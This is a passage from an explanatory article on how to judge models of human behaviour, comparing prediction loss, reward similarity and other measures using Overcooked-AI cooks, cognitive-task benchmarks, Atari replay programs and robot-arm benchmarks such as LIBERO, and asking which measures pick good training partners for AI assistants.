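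In one respect, the loss exaggerates the difference. A cook who bumps into a counter stays in place, so to a partner it looks much like a cook who is waiting. If Model C stepped into a doorway instead, it would be in the partner's way. Neither score shows which of these Model C does, since the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to what the person did, not on what the model would do instead.

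### Simulated humans fitted to one measure each

A version of Model C appears in the appendix of the 2022 Overcooked-AI paper. Yang and colleagues built three simulated humans and used one in their main experiment. Three settings make the simulated humans imperfect by controlling how often they wait and how much noise there is in their individual moves and their choice of task.

The researchers fitted the model in the main experiment to the share of time that real players spend waiting, and set both kinds of noise in it to zero. They fitted another model to people's individual actions, and the last mainly to the reward that people earned.

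| Simulated human fitted to | Probability of waiting | Loss on people's actions | Reward fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 50% | 1.62 | 0.631 |
| Individual actions | 45% | 1.81 | 0.318 |
| Reward | 4% | 3.19 | 0.805 |

The model fitted to reward earns the most human-like reward but has by far the highest prediction loss. It waits on about 4% of steps, or slightly more if its noisy moves sometimes turn into waits, while people wait on roughly half.

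The model also predicts people's other actions badly. It gives waiting a probability of at least 4%, so its loss on people's waits is at most 3.22. Its average loss over all actions is 3.19, so its loss on the other actions must be above 3.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 4% for the action the person took. Random guessing would give 17%. The model seems to lose time by making wrong moves, whereas people lose time by pausing.

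Yang and colleagues don't say what the reward is a fraction of, but it is probably what people earned, because they describe 0.805 as the most human-like of the three. If so, even the simulated human fitted to reward earned about a fifth less than people did.

Quite different settings may have matched people's reward more closely, and a single reward can't determine three settings. The simulated human fitted to waiting time earned 63% of people's reward while waiting half the time. If its reward rises in proportion to the time it spends moving, it would match people's reward by waiting on 20% of steps, since 0.631 × 0.8/0.5 is 1.01. It would then wait too little and make no wrong moves.

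Two problems make it hard to compare the reported losses of 1.62 and 1.81. First, the simulated human fitted to waiting time is a special case of the one fitted to actions, with the noise turned off. A search for the lowest loss should therefore have reached 1.62 or less, but it stopped at 1.81, so it probably missed the best settings. Second, a simulated human without noise gives most actions a probability of zero. Its loss would be infinite unless the researchers set a minimum probability, and the value of 1.62 depends on that minimum. Even with these problems, a loss of 3.19 is far worse than random guessing.

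### Acting well and predicting people

In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) tested seven open models and one commercial model, Jev, on 24 psychological tasks. Most of the models return a choice without writing any text. For three of the tasks, Hou measured both how well a model predicts people's choices and how well it does when it acts alone.

One of these was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which has a hidden rule that changes. The table shows results for 75 people, two of the open models, and a learning model that Hou fitted to 300 other people. A player can make a mistake by repeating a rule that has just failed or by dropping one that has just worked.

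| Player | Correct | Repeats a wrong rule | Drops a right rule | Loss on people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.0% | 7.3% | 1.9% | – |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 1.386 |
| Nox | 32.1% | 32.5% | 11.9% | 1.552 |
| Minitaur, choosing at random by its probabilities | 27.1% | 16.9% | 16.8% | 1.344 |
| Minitaur, always taking its most probable choice | 34.3% | 48.5% | 3.7% | 1.344 |
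| Learning model fitted to people | 48.9% | 9.5% | 4.6% | 0.840 |

In the main comparison, where each model chose in its usual way, Nox was the most accurate of the open models but predicted people's choices worse than random guessing did. Every open model was less accurate than people, so Nox's score was also the closest to theirs, and someone choosing among them by reward similarity would have picked a poor predictor.

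Minitaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored more like people but behaved less like them when it always took its most probable choice. Its accuracy moved seven points closer to people's, but it repeated wrong rules on almost half of all trials, nearly seven times as often as people. Its prediction loss was the same whether or not it chose this way.

The measures can also agree, as they did for the learning model. Its accuracy was within about a point of people's, it made similar errors, and it predicted their choices much better than any of the open models did.

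The measures agreed on the horizon task as well, at least about which open model was best. Nox had the lowest prediction loss (0.408) and the highest average reward (56.2, against 50.0 for random guessing). A Rescorla–Wagner formula fitted to people predicted them slightly better (a loss of 0.400) but earned less (54.6). Hou compared these rewards with each other but not with what people earned. If the formula earns about as much as people, Nox earns more than people.

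The six people in Hou's test picked the less familiar option at the first free choice in this task 10 percentage points more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. Given the same histories, the eight models predicted changes between −0.5 and 2.6 points. So even the open model that led on both scores largely failed to predict the effect the task is meant to measure, although six people is a small sample.

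In the third task, Mouselab, the player can uncover the values of points on a map before choosing a route. People had to pay for each value they uncovered. When the models acted alone, Hou let them uncover values for free and had the program choose the best route from what they had seen. The general-purpose model Qwen uncovered 15.5 values per round and earned 17.40, close to the 17.55 available for uncovering everything. But it predicted people worse than random guessing did, with a prediction loss of 2.464 against 1.634. Jev uncovered 3.3 values and earned 8.21, but predicted people best, with a loss of 1.458.

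A high reward is only weak evidence that a model is human-like here, because people faced a different problem. Looking at everything is sensible when there is no penalty for it, but may be wasteful otherwise. Researchers can compare rewards fairly only if people and models face the same penalties.

Hou's benchmark also treats higher scores as better, which is reasonable for testing skill but differs from reward similarity. In one learning task, people had to remember which of three responses was right for each of several items, and they were right 80.2% of the time. Given the same people's histories, Nox was right 86.3% of the time and another model, Intern-Decision, 77.8%. The benchmark ranks Nox first, although Intern-Decision's score is closer to people's.

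Intern-Decision also responds to difficulty more like people than Nox does. Going from two items to six lowered people's accuracy by 12.7 points, Intern-Decision's by 11.4 and Nox's by 4.8. But Intern-Decision still learns differently from people. With six items, its accuracy rose by 61 points between the first and tenth time it saw an item, while people's rose by 46. It started below people and ended above them, so the difference is less visible in average accuracy.

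Cao and colleagues compared agents' skill with their human-likeness on 17 tasks that have a clear best answer. They scored human-likeness using networks trained on human behaviour. Agents that performed better tended to have higher human-likeness scores, but the rank correlation averaged only 0.43. On N-back, giving an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna a full record of earlier items raised its accuracy from 50% to 78% but slightly lowered its human-likeness score, partly because the score favours repetitive answers.

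### Comparing errors and movements

Two players with the same score may fail on different items. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of image-recognition models, measures whether a model and people make mistakes on the same images. Suppose both are right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 64% of images and both be wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% just by chance. The measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

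κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they in fact agree on 84% of the images, κ is 0.5. A model that is as accurate as people but makes mistakes unrelated to theirs has a κ of zero.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes comparing error patterns and response times as well as accuracy, and combining the three results in a weighted sum. The separate results are more informative than the sum, because a good match on accuracy could offset a bad match on error patterns.

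For physical tasks, researchers can compare movements directly. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two agents to open a door with a simulated robot hand. One used ordinary reinforcement learning and opened the door in 96% of runs. The other used the same method but had to build its movements from short sequences learned from human demonstrations, and it succeeded in 93% of runs.

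The researchers compared the agents' movements with people's using dynamic time warping, which lines up two paths by stretching or compressing parts of them in time, then adds up the remaining distances. They scaled the result so that 1 means as close to people's runs as those runs are to each other, and 0 means no closer than random movement. The ordinary agent scored −0.06 and the other agent scored 0.76.

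The 19 people who judged videos of the agents noticed the difference. The ordinary agent pressed the handle with the back of its hand and pulled the door without gripping it properly, and one judge said the agent "opened the door rudely". Across four tasks, judges who saw an agent next to a real person mistook the ordinary agent for the person 24% of the time and the other agent 39% of the time. Judges who couldn't tell agent from person would be wrong 50% of the time.

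These measures have limits too. Guo and colleagues had only 25 human runs per task and kept a tenth of them, two or three runs, for the comparison. Time warping also hides differences in pace because it can match a long pause with a single moment, so a cook that never pauses could get a perfect score for its path. Model C would also pass, since it stays in place when it bumps into the counter, but comparing sequences of actions instead of positions would reveal the difference.

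Judges can also mistake a human for a model. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) reports a test of a related method in which one of 22 judges decided that a real person's run was not human. The person, who was moving a ball by remote control, had overshot the target and corrected the movement twice.

### Averages over different people

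A model can match the distribution of people's rewards without resembling any individual. In the kitchen example, half the pairs always deliver three soups and the other half always deliver eleven. A model that picks one of these two speeds at random before each game produces the same distribution. But its score changes from one game to the next half the time, whereas a real pair's score never changes. Researchers need several games by the same players to see this difference.

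Researchers rarely have enough recordings of human play. The three simulated humans in the 2022 appendix were based on recordings from *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021), which had 28 to 31 games for each of four kitchens. Knott and colleagues considered training a separate clone for each person but could not collect enough games per person.

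Knott and colleagues had also removed games with low scores, using rules of thumb for whether both players were engaged. That makes sense for training a useful partner, but it changes what "human reward" means. Suppose ten pairs deliver eight soups each and two distracted pairs deliver two each. The average is seven soups with the distracted pairs and eight without them. A model that delivers eight soups matches the engaged pairs but scores one soup above the average for the whole group.

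### Preferences that the score leaves out

A person may also earn less than they could because they want something other than points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen where cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup. Onion soup scores better because the tomatoes are far away, but a player might dislike onions and cook only with tomatoes.

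Suppose a skilled player who prefers tomato soup delivers six tomato soups without making a mistake. A model that tends to make onion soup and often takes wrong turns might deliver six onion soups. If both soups are worth the same, the model earns the same reward as the player, even though it is less skilled and makes a different soup.

The difference between earning a human's reward and acting like a human matters to a partner. Yu and colleagues paired several assistants with a simple program that kept putting tomatoes in the pots. Three assistants that had trained only with partners pursuing the game's own score averaged between 16 and 23 points, while one that had also trained with partners who had other preferences averaged 278.

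To create those partners, Yu and colleagues gave each one a hidden reward based on what happens in the game:

hidden reward = Σ (weight of event × number of times it happens)

The events include picking up an onion and delivering a soup. For example, if a player's reward is 20 for a delivery and −10 for each onion they pick up, a three-onion soup earns them −10 in total. That player would rather not make the soup at all, however good they are at the game.

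However, a researcher can always explain a gap between people's reward and the best possible one by a hidden preference, unless something limits which preferences are allowed. Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed policy is a best choice under some hidden reward. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy equally good. Different hidden rewards can also lead to the same policy, so a researcher may not be able to tell from a person's behaviour which one they have.

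Counting events can distinguish some players who earn the same reward. Six tomato soups take 18 tomatoes and six onion soups take 18 onions, so the counts immediately separate the skilled player from the clumsy model. Yu and colleagues used such counts to find partners that behaved alike and remove the duplicates. They also compared real games with games played by clones from the 2019 Overcooked-AI study, and found that the clones covered only a narrow part of what people do. The counts don't show why a player acts a certain way. A player who uses only tomatoes may dislike onions, or may not have noticed that the onions are closer.

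Changing the instructions can help show whether a habit is a preference. Yu and colleagues let 60 volunteers play freely, then asked them to score as highly as possible. If a habit disappears in the second stage, it was probably a preference that the player could set aside. But some players still favoured tomatoes when they were trying to score, either because the preference was strong or because they didn't know that onions were faster.

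Researchers could separate these explanations by telling players which soup is faster, then gradually raising the value of onion soup. A player who had misjudged the distances should switch as soon as they are told, while one who dislikes onions should switch only when the extra points outweigh that dislike. A good model of the player who dislikes onions should switch at about the same soup value as the player does.

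## How does memorising demonstrations defeat the reward comparison?

Suppose a program stores one recorded kitchen game as a table of 400 rows, each containing both cooks' actions at one time step. The program plays by carrying out the rows in order, regardless of what is happening in the kitchen. If the recorded pair delivered seven soups and earned 140 points, the program does too. Yang and colleagues doubted that similarity of reward is a reliable measure because of this kind of copying.

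The rows need step numbers because a table that listed one action for each situation would fail whenever a cook paused. If a cook waits for three steps and then turns left while nothing else in the kitchen changes, all four steps begin in the same situation, but the table would need two different actions for that situation.

The program can also store many games and pick one at random before each run. Its rewards then have the same average and spread as people's at every point in the game. Its pauses, wrong turns and choices of ingredient match too, because they are copied from people, so comparing errors, movements or counts of events doesn't distinguish it from a person. But it contains no information about what people would do in any other situation, so an assistant that practised with it would see recorded actions that don't change in response to its own.

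### What an exact replay requires

The replay is exact if the game begins from the recorded position, nothing in it happens by chance, and the partner replays its own part. Overcooked-AI's rules involve no chance, and each layout fixes where the cooks start, as *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes. Researchers usually pair a model with a copy of itself, so the copy can replay the other half of the recorded game.

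If the two copies pick their recordings separately, the replay usually fails. Carroll and colleagues had about 16 games per layout, so the copies would pick the same one only about one time in 16. Otherwise, one cook eventually stands where the other needs to walk. The blocked cook loses a step, so every later move starts from the wrong square, and it tries to pick up onions from an empty counter and to serve soup at a wall.

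Moving the starting position has the same effect from the first step. But a short list of starting positions isn't enough, because the program can store a recording for each one and choose the one that matches how the kitchen looks at the beginning.

Random slips do more damage. Suppose that at each step one cook has a 0.5% chance of slipping, or doing something other than the recorded action. Only 13% of replays (0.995⁴⁰⁰) then match the recording for all 400 steps. On average, a replay matches it for the first 43% of the game. If the recorded soups came at a steady pace and the program delivers nothing after its first slip, it averages three soups instead of seven. A cook who watches the kitchen slips just as often, about twice per game, but usually recovers within a step or two.

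### Memorised games on the Atari

Researchers who train programs to play video games had this problem with the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console. Almost all the games start the same way every time and involve no chance. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes a program called the Brute, which repeats the best sequence of actions it has found and occasionally tries a random change. It exploits the same conditions as the kitchen replay, though it doesn't copy people. In an earlier test, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

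The paper's remedy was *sticky actions*, where at every step there is a 25% chance that the console repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from the screen image, went from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders.

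The paper also discusses random starts, such as making the program do nothing for a random number of steps or begin partway through a human game. Programs like the Brute still do well, because everything after the start remains predictable. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, made sticky actions the default.

Sticky actions would also expose a model that replays a recorded kitchen game. If the recorded cook changes action 100 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about three in ten trillion. But the recorded people played without sticky actions, and their scores would also have been lower with them. For a fair comparison of reward, people have to play with sticky actions too.

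### How prediction loss treats a replay

The replay program gives probability 1 to every action in its recording, so its prediction loss on that game is zero. On any other game, its loss is infinite as soon as the person does something different. A softer version might give 0.99 to the stored action and 0.002 to each of the other five, which makes its loss on the recording 0.01.

Suppose that in both the stored game and a held-out game, the cook waits on 55% of steps and takes each of the other actions on 9%, with no connection between the two games. The stored action then matches the person's on 34% of steps, and the loss on the held-out game is

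0.34 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.66 × (−ln 0.002) = 4.1

Random guessing would give a loss of 1.79. Held-out loss therefore reveals the failure of a model that scores perfectly on reward similarity. For the plain clones that never delivered a soup, the failure showed up in their reward but not in their loss.

Held-out loss is less effective at detecting partial memorisation. A table for one kitchen could list what people usually did at each square with each item in hand. For example, when they stood beside the pot holding an onion, they turned to the pot and pressed "interact". This table predicts new games in the same kitchen well, and following it may even deliver soups, but it is useless if someone moves the pot to the opposite wall. Similarly, a model that has learned one player's favourite route predicts that player's held-out games better than a stranger's.

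A model that memorises demonstrations will also score well if researchers hold out random time steps instead of whole games, because almost every held-out step has neighbours in the training data from a fraction of a second earlier and later.

### The 2022 models trained on one layout

Besides the models trained on 40 kitchens, Yang and colleagues trained cloned cooks on games from one test layout at a time. These had an average loss of 1.02 on their training games and 1.10 on validation games without the optimal behaviour prior, and 0.99 and 1.12 with it. The models trained on other kitchens had losses of 1.60 to 1.70 on the same layouts. The researchers tentatively attributed the lower loss of the single-layout models to memorisation by a network with more parameters than it needed.

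If so, the networks probably memorised the kitchen and not the games. The simulated human waits at random, and only a model that had stored the games could predict on which steps. Ignoring ties between equally good moves, the simulated human's unpredictability is at most 0.69, so a model that had stored the games would have a training loss well below that, but the single-layout models' training loss was about 1.0. Their validation loss was also only 0.08 to 0.13 higher than their training loss, compared with 0.26 to 0.61 higher for the models trained on 40 kitchens.

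However, the validation figures may be a little too good. Yang and colleagues stopped training when the loss on the test data began to rise, so the test data had some influence on the models. They also describe 20 simulated games on each test layout. Counting both cooks, those games contain 16,000 actions, the same number as in each single-layout training set. Unless they generated more games, the training and validation games overlapped.

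The main comparison was better protected against memorisation because none of the test layouts appeared in the cloning data. A stored game or a table for one kitchen would have earned almost no reward on those layouts. The self-play agent that supplied the prior had trained on about 1.5 million layouts out of ten trillion, so it is very unlikely to have seen the test layouts either. When the models with the prior delivered soups, they were using skills that carried over to a new kitchen.

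But the same simulated human played every game in every kitchen. A model could memorise that player's habits, such as how often it waits and which task it does next, and no test would have shown whether the model could predict anyone else.

### Robots that look up their actions

A model can fit its training data closely and still perform poorly. Cowling also scored the robot-arm models on 12 demonstrations that all of them had trained on. Models trained on those 12 alone fitted them almost perfectly but succeeded least often on the robot, so choosing the model with the lowest training loss would have meant choosing the least successful one. As Cowling added demonstrations, the fit got worse and the robot did better. The rank correlation between training loss and success, which should be negative if a closer fit means better performance, was +0.86 for ACT, +0.67 for SmolVLA and +0.51 for π0.5.

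He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that Diffusion Policy, one of the methods in Cowling's comparison, in effect memorises a table of its training actions. They taught a robot arm to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. They then measured how closely the arm's movements followed the recordings:

similarity = 1 − (distance to the nearest recording / distance between the two nearest recordings)

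An exact replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between two recordings scores 0.5. When the cup was in a familiar place, the scores were close to 1. When the cup was between familiar places, the arm followed one of the neighbouring recordings almost exactly instead of blending them. Even when the researchers replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog, the model produced a movement from its training data.

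He and colleagues then built an explicit table that finds the stored moment that looks most like the present one and carries out the actions that came next. With the cup in familiar places, the table and Diffusion Policy both succeeded every time, but the table needed 0.34% of Diffusion Policy's computing time. They tested only small datasets and suggest that models with much more data may learn to generalise.

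A table like this is harder to expose than the 400-row kitchen table because it takes a new observation of the scene after each short run of actions. If the arm slips, it can continue from a different recording.

A program that memorises demonstrations can also do well on a standard test. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, wrote a program that compares the present moment with about 137,000 stored ones and blends the actions that followed in the 13 most similar demonstrations. It has no trained policy, but it succeeded in 91.7% of runs, a higher rate than three of the nine published robot models they tested. Following only the most similar demonstration, it succeeded in 78.6%. With a tenth of the demonstrations, the blended version succeeded in 77.4%. LIBERO's demonstrations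 cover its tasks densely, which makes looking up an action unusually effective.

### Changing the robot's task

Several research teams have changed LIBERO to find out whether models that do well on it are replaying their training data. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved objects, replaced them and altered the tasks, and tested three models that succeeded in over 90% of the original runs. On one group of tasks, moving the objects reduced the success rate to zero for two of the models and to 38% for the third, π0.5.

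Some of the failures looked like replays of memorised demonstrations. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm reached for where the bottle usually stood and grasped at nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm carried out the usual task.

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a drop doesn't prove memorisation. The altered scenes lie outside the range of the training data, where a model that had learned a general rule might also fail. Jiang and colleagues therefore made changes within that range. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, blocks can start anywhere within certain limits during training, but the standard test always puts them in the same places. When the researchers drew new starting places from the training range, one model's average fell from 4.17 to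 3.14 completed tasks out of five, and two other models also got worse. This kind of overfitting can also arise without memorised demonstrations, if developers keep adjusting their models to a fixed test.

Drawing new starting positions with LIBERO's official generator changed three models' success rates by less than one percentage point. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because the generator moves objects so little that Zhou and colleagues call the differences imperceptible.

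A test is also weak if its changes leave the recorded movements usable. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies conditions such as lighting, camera angle, the wording of instructions and the arm's starting pose. On a sample of these variations, Grachev and colleagues' lookup program succeeded in 82.4% of runs. It beat seven of the nine robot models, and its success rate dropped the least of any program tested. A model can therefore pass most of this test by recognising a familiar scene and repeating the recorded movements.

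Newer models perform much better under some of the changes. *LIBERO-Plus* reports a success rate of 31.9% for the model OpenVLA-OFT when the arm starts in a new pose. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% for its own model in the same test. That model's success rate is 87.8% over all the variations, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks, and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult for it.

### What each safeguard detects

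The same kinds of change can test a model of human behaviour. Each detects some forms of copying and misses others:

| Safeguard | Copying it detects | Copying it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New layouts | Stored games, and habits that suit only one kitchen | Habits of the people in the training data |
| New people | Habits of the people in the training data | Habits that suit only one kitchen |
| Varied starts | A single stored game | A stored game for each start |
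| Random disturbances | Any fixed sequence of actions | A table that looks up the most similar moment |
| Unfamiliar partners | Sequences that rely on the recorded partner's moves | Replays in kitchens where the cooks rarely meet |
| Distance to the nearest training example | Success only in familiar situations | Differences that the distance measure ignores |

A model can fail these tests without merely replaying demonstrations. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) studied why agents in the original Overcooked-AI do badly with unfamiliar partners. They found that the main cause was situations missing from training, and that adding such situations reduced the failures. So a human model that fails with a new partner may have been trained on too few situations, although it is a poor training partner for an assistant in either case.

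Researchers can measure distance without a new test by sorting the results they already have. In Cowling's study, the two ball positions with the lowest success rates across all models (22% and 25%) were 60 mm and 38 mm from the nearest position in the 12-demonstration training set. The position with the highest success rate (45%) was 9 mm away. With 200 demonstrations, every test position was within 11 mm of a training position, and distance no longer predicted failure. There were only ten positions, so the pattern could be due to something else about them.

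Distance can also serve as a warning while a model is running. The table from He and colleagues raises a flag if nothing in its memory is similar enough to the present scene, but the threshold is hard to choose. In a version that used only camera images, a strict threshold flagged all seven altered scenes in their test. A looser one flagged two, and the table chose the right movement in the other five, where the strict threshold would have stopped the robot.

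### People repeat routines too

A cook who has found a good route from the onions to the pot may take it dozens of times, and a model of that cook should reproduce it. Similarity to a recording therefore isn't enough to show that a model has memorised the recording.

The length of a match helps to show whether a model has copied a recording or just has the same routine. The toy cook waits at random on half the steps, so the chance of the cook repeating a particular pattern of waits and moves is 1 in 1,024 over ten steps and about 1 in 10³⁰ over 100. A ten-step match may therefore come from a shared routine, but a model that matches the recording for 100 steps has almost certainly copied it.

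Real people's pauses are less random than that, so a better baseline is how closely new human games resemble the recordings. He and colleagues recorded each cup position only once, so they couldn't measure how closely a person's second reach for the same cup would have matched the first. Their results with the cup between familiar positions are more informative, because a person would reach for the cup's actual position.

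Grachev and colleagues compared how far each robot model's actions were from the nearest training example with how far held-out demonstrations were. The models' median squared distance was between 0.62 and 0.99 times that of the held-out demonstrations. A ratio of 0.99 means that the model's actions were typically about as far from the training data as a held-out demonstration.

Even 0.62 doesn't prove copying. If two people make the same movement with independent random wobbles, the squared distance between them is on average twice the squared distance from either one to the wobble-free movement. A model that had learned the movement without the wobbles would therefore also be closer to the recordings than a new person is.

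Researchers can learn more by interrupting the routine, for example by swapping the onions and the dishes between games. A person may walk to the old place once or twice before changing route. A replay goes there for the whole game, while a self-play agent that reads the new layout correctly never does. If people also play in the altered kitchen, researchers can compare how many wrong trips each player makes before adapting.

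## Do these scores identify the best model for training or testing an AI assistant?

An assistant practises with a human model but has to work with people. Let Ĥ be the human model, H the real person and BR(Ĥ) the best response to the model, the assistant policy that earns the most with it. The model's usefulness for training is the average reward that this policy earns with the person:

usefulness of Ĥ = reward(BR(Ĥ), H)

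Prediction loss and reward similarity compare Ĥ with H directly. Neither involves an assistant, so only experiments can show whether these scores identify models that are useful for training or testing one.

Yang and colleagues describe the usual way to look for a best response, which is to treat the human model as part of the game. The rules and the model together then determine what follows each of the assistant's actions, so the assistant can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, as if it were playing alone. The result only approximates the true best response.

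### How an assistant exploits its partner's errors

Reinforcement learning tries many strategies with the model and keeps those that get the most reward. If the model's errors about people make a strategy look better than it is, training favours that strategy. Yang and colleagues point out that this draws the assistant towards situations that don't come up when people play with each other, where a model trained on human games is least reliable.

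For example, suppose a kitchen has a narrow doorway. In the recordings, two people meet head-on there on only one step in 1,000, and when they do, each steps aside half the time. The human model steps aside 99% of the time. This error adds 1.61 to its loss on those steps, but only 0.0016 to its average loss.

An assistant that goes round the doorway delivers seven soups with any partner. One that pushes straight through delivers nine with the model but only four with people, who often don't give way. Pushing through is therefore the best response to the model, even though it delivers three fewer soups with people than going round. The model's error about who gives way hardly affects its prediction loss because people rarely meet in the doorway, but an assistant that pushes through causes such a meeting on every trip.

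Carroll and colleagues explain why wrong expectations do more harm in cooperative games than in competitive ones. In their competitive example, an agent that assumes a perfect opponent chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, but it gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, an agent that assumes a perfect partner chooses a move that should earn them both 8 points, but they get 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

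### From a cloned cook to 60 people

Carroll and colleagues tested assistants with a partner they had not trained with. For each of five kitchens, they split their recordings in half and cloned a human model from each half. One clone was the assistant's training partner, and the other stood in for the human in the tests. The assistants began training in self-play and gradually switched to the training clone, which worked better than using the clone from the start.

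Agents trained only with other agents did very well with partners like themselves and much worse with the test clone. Assistants trained with a different clone did better with the test clone, but not as well as agents that had trained with it, because the two clones differ.

The drop in performance was much larger for assistants that planned ahead than for those that learned by reinforcement. In the two kitchens where planning was practical, a planner using the test clone's policy did well with that clone, but one using the training clone's policy got stuck in loops, even though both clones imitated people from the same pool.

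The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. People earned significantly more with the clone-trained assistant than with either of the two types trained without human data. They earned more with it in three kitchens, and about as much as with the better of the other two types in the remaining two kitchens.

The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn to work around a partner that doesn't adapt, but the test clone couldn't. In the ring-shaped kitchen, for instance, agents trained without human data usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

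Both scores were useful here. On recordings of people playing with the agents, the clones had a much lower prediction loss than the self-play agents, and they were better training partners. The clone-trained assistants did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens where the clones earned significantly less than people. But five kitchens are too few to establish a pattern, and these two are also hard for other reasons.

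Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the clones succeeded by exposing the assistant to more varied situations, rather than by resembling people, since a clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent. The researchers did not rule this out, but they thought it unlikely because agents trained with a varied population of partners had the same problems as self-play agents, and so did planners, which can cope with any situation.

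### The assistants of 2022

Yang and colleagues trained an assistant with each of their four human models and tested each one with the simulated human on the five test layouts. The assistants trained with the two prior-based models earned the most reward on almost all layouts, sometimes by small margins. The assistant trained with the plain clone did worse than the self-play agent.

This could not have been predicted from held-out loss, because the plain clone's loss was almost the same as those of the two prior-based models. Reward similarity correctly ranks the prior-based models above the plain clone, which never delivered a soup. It is less helpful for choosing between the plain clone and the self-play agent, because the clone earned far too little reward and the self-play agent earned far too much.

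In this kitchen, training with a partner that was too good did less harm than training with one that was too weak. Yang and colleagues think this is because people and self-play agents use similar strategies and differ mainly in speed. An assistant can learn sensible teamwork from a partner that never pauses, but it probably learns little from one that gets stuck before the first delivery. As an assistant, however, the self-play agent often forced the simulated human to change its path, while the assistants trained with the prior-based models kept out of the simulated human's way.

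The researchers also trained specialist assistants, each on a single test layout with the more accurate clone made for that layout. The assistants trained across many kitchens had never practised on the test layouts, but on most of them they did about as well as the specialists or better. Yang and colleagues suggest that varied practice helps reinforcement learning find better policies. A more accurate clone can therefore be less useful for training if the assistant practises with it in fewer kitchens.

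All of these tests used a simulated human, so they don't show which assistant real people would do best with.

### Eight models of drivers and six of people handing over an object

Jiang and colleagues tested directly, in two tasks, whether a model's resemblance to people predicts its value as a training partner. In one, a robot car drives on a three-lane motorway and earns reward for going fast without crashing. In the other, a robot hand must reach the hand of a person passing it an object.

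The eight driving models were:

- three standard traffic formulas, called Gipps, Krauß and IDM, with settings fitted to recordings of German motorways
- three neural networks trained to imitate the recorded drivers: a simple network, a mixture network that can represent several alternative actions, and an attention network that also uses the recent past
- two models that accelerate and steer at random.

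The six handover models were two geometric formulas for hand movements, a "movement primitive" model that generates variations on recorded movements, and three neural networks like those for driving.

The researchers built every model twice, from separate sets of recordings, and used one version to train robots and the other to test them. Each robot trained with a single model and was then tested with every test model for its task. The researchers measured how useful the training model was by the robot's average reward across those tests.

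The other half of the experiment measured how closely each model's behaviour resembled people's. The researchers summarised each movement as a short list of numbers, using either principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, or an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. They then applied several measures to the lists.

*Fréchet distance* compares averages and spreads. For a single number such as speed, it is

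(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

The recorded drivers' speeds averaged 31.2 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 5.3. The Gipps model's speeds averaged 28.6, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so its distance on speed alone would be about 8.3, compared with 0.03 for the mixture network.

*Density* and *coverage* both use a ball around each human example, just large enough to reach a fixed number of its nearest human neighbours. Density counts how often the model's examples fall inside these balls. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one of the model's examples. A model that always produces the same typical movement can have high density, but its coverage will be low.

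The researchers also compared people and models on individual features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance to the car in front. For each feature, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human distribution and the model's, then averaged the results. They used two further measures to compare the variety of the movements. All these measures are separate from prediction loss and reward similarity but, like reward similarity, they are based on how a model behaves when it acts by itself.

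To find out whether a measure identifies useful partners, Jiang and colleagues looked at the model it ranks as most human and calculated the *regret* of choosing it:

regret = (best robot's reward − chosen robot's reward) / (best robot's reward − worst robot's reward)

Here, the chosen robot is the one trained with the top-ranked model. If three robots average 28, 25 and 20 points, choosing the one with 25 gives a regret of 3/8, or 0.375. Regret is 0 when the top-ranked model is the best training partner and 1 when it is the worst.

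| Measure | Regret in driving | Regret in handover |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, PCA | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance, autoencoder | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density, PCA | Mostly 0.01, once 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Density, autoencoder | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Coverage, PCA | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Divergence in speed | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Divergence in acceleration | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Average divergence over all features | 0.00 | 1.00 |

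The ranges come from changing technical settings, such as the size of the autoencoder. No measure worked in every case. Density came closest, but using it often led to bad choices in the driving task when the researchers used an autoencoder. Choosing by average divergence gave the best partner in one task and the worst in the other.

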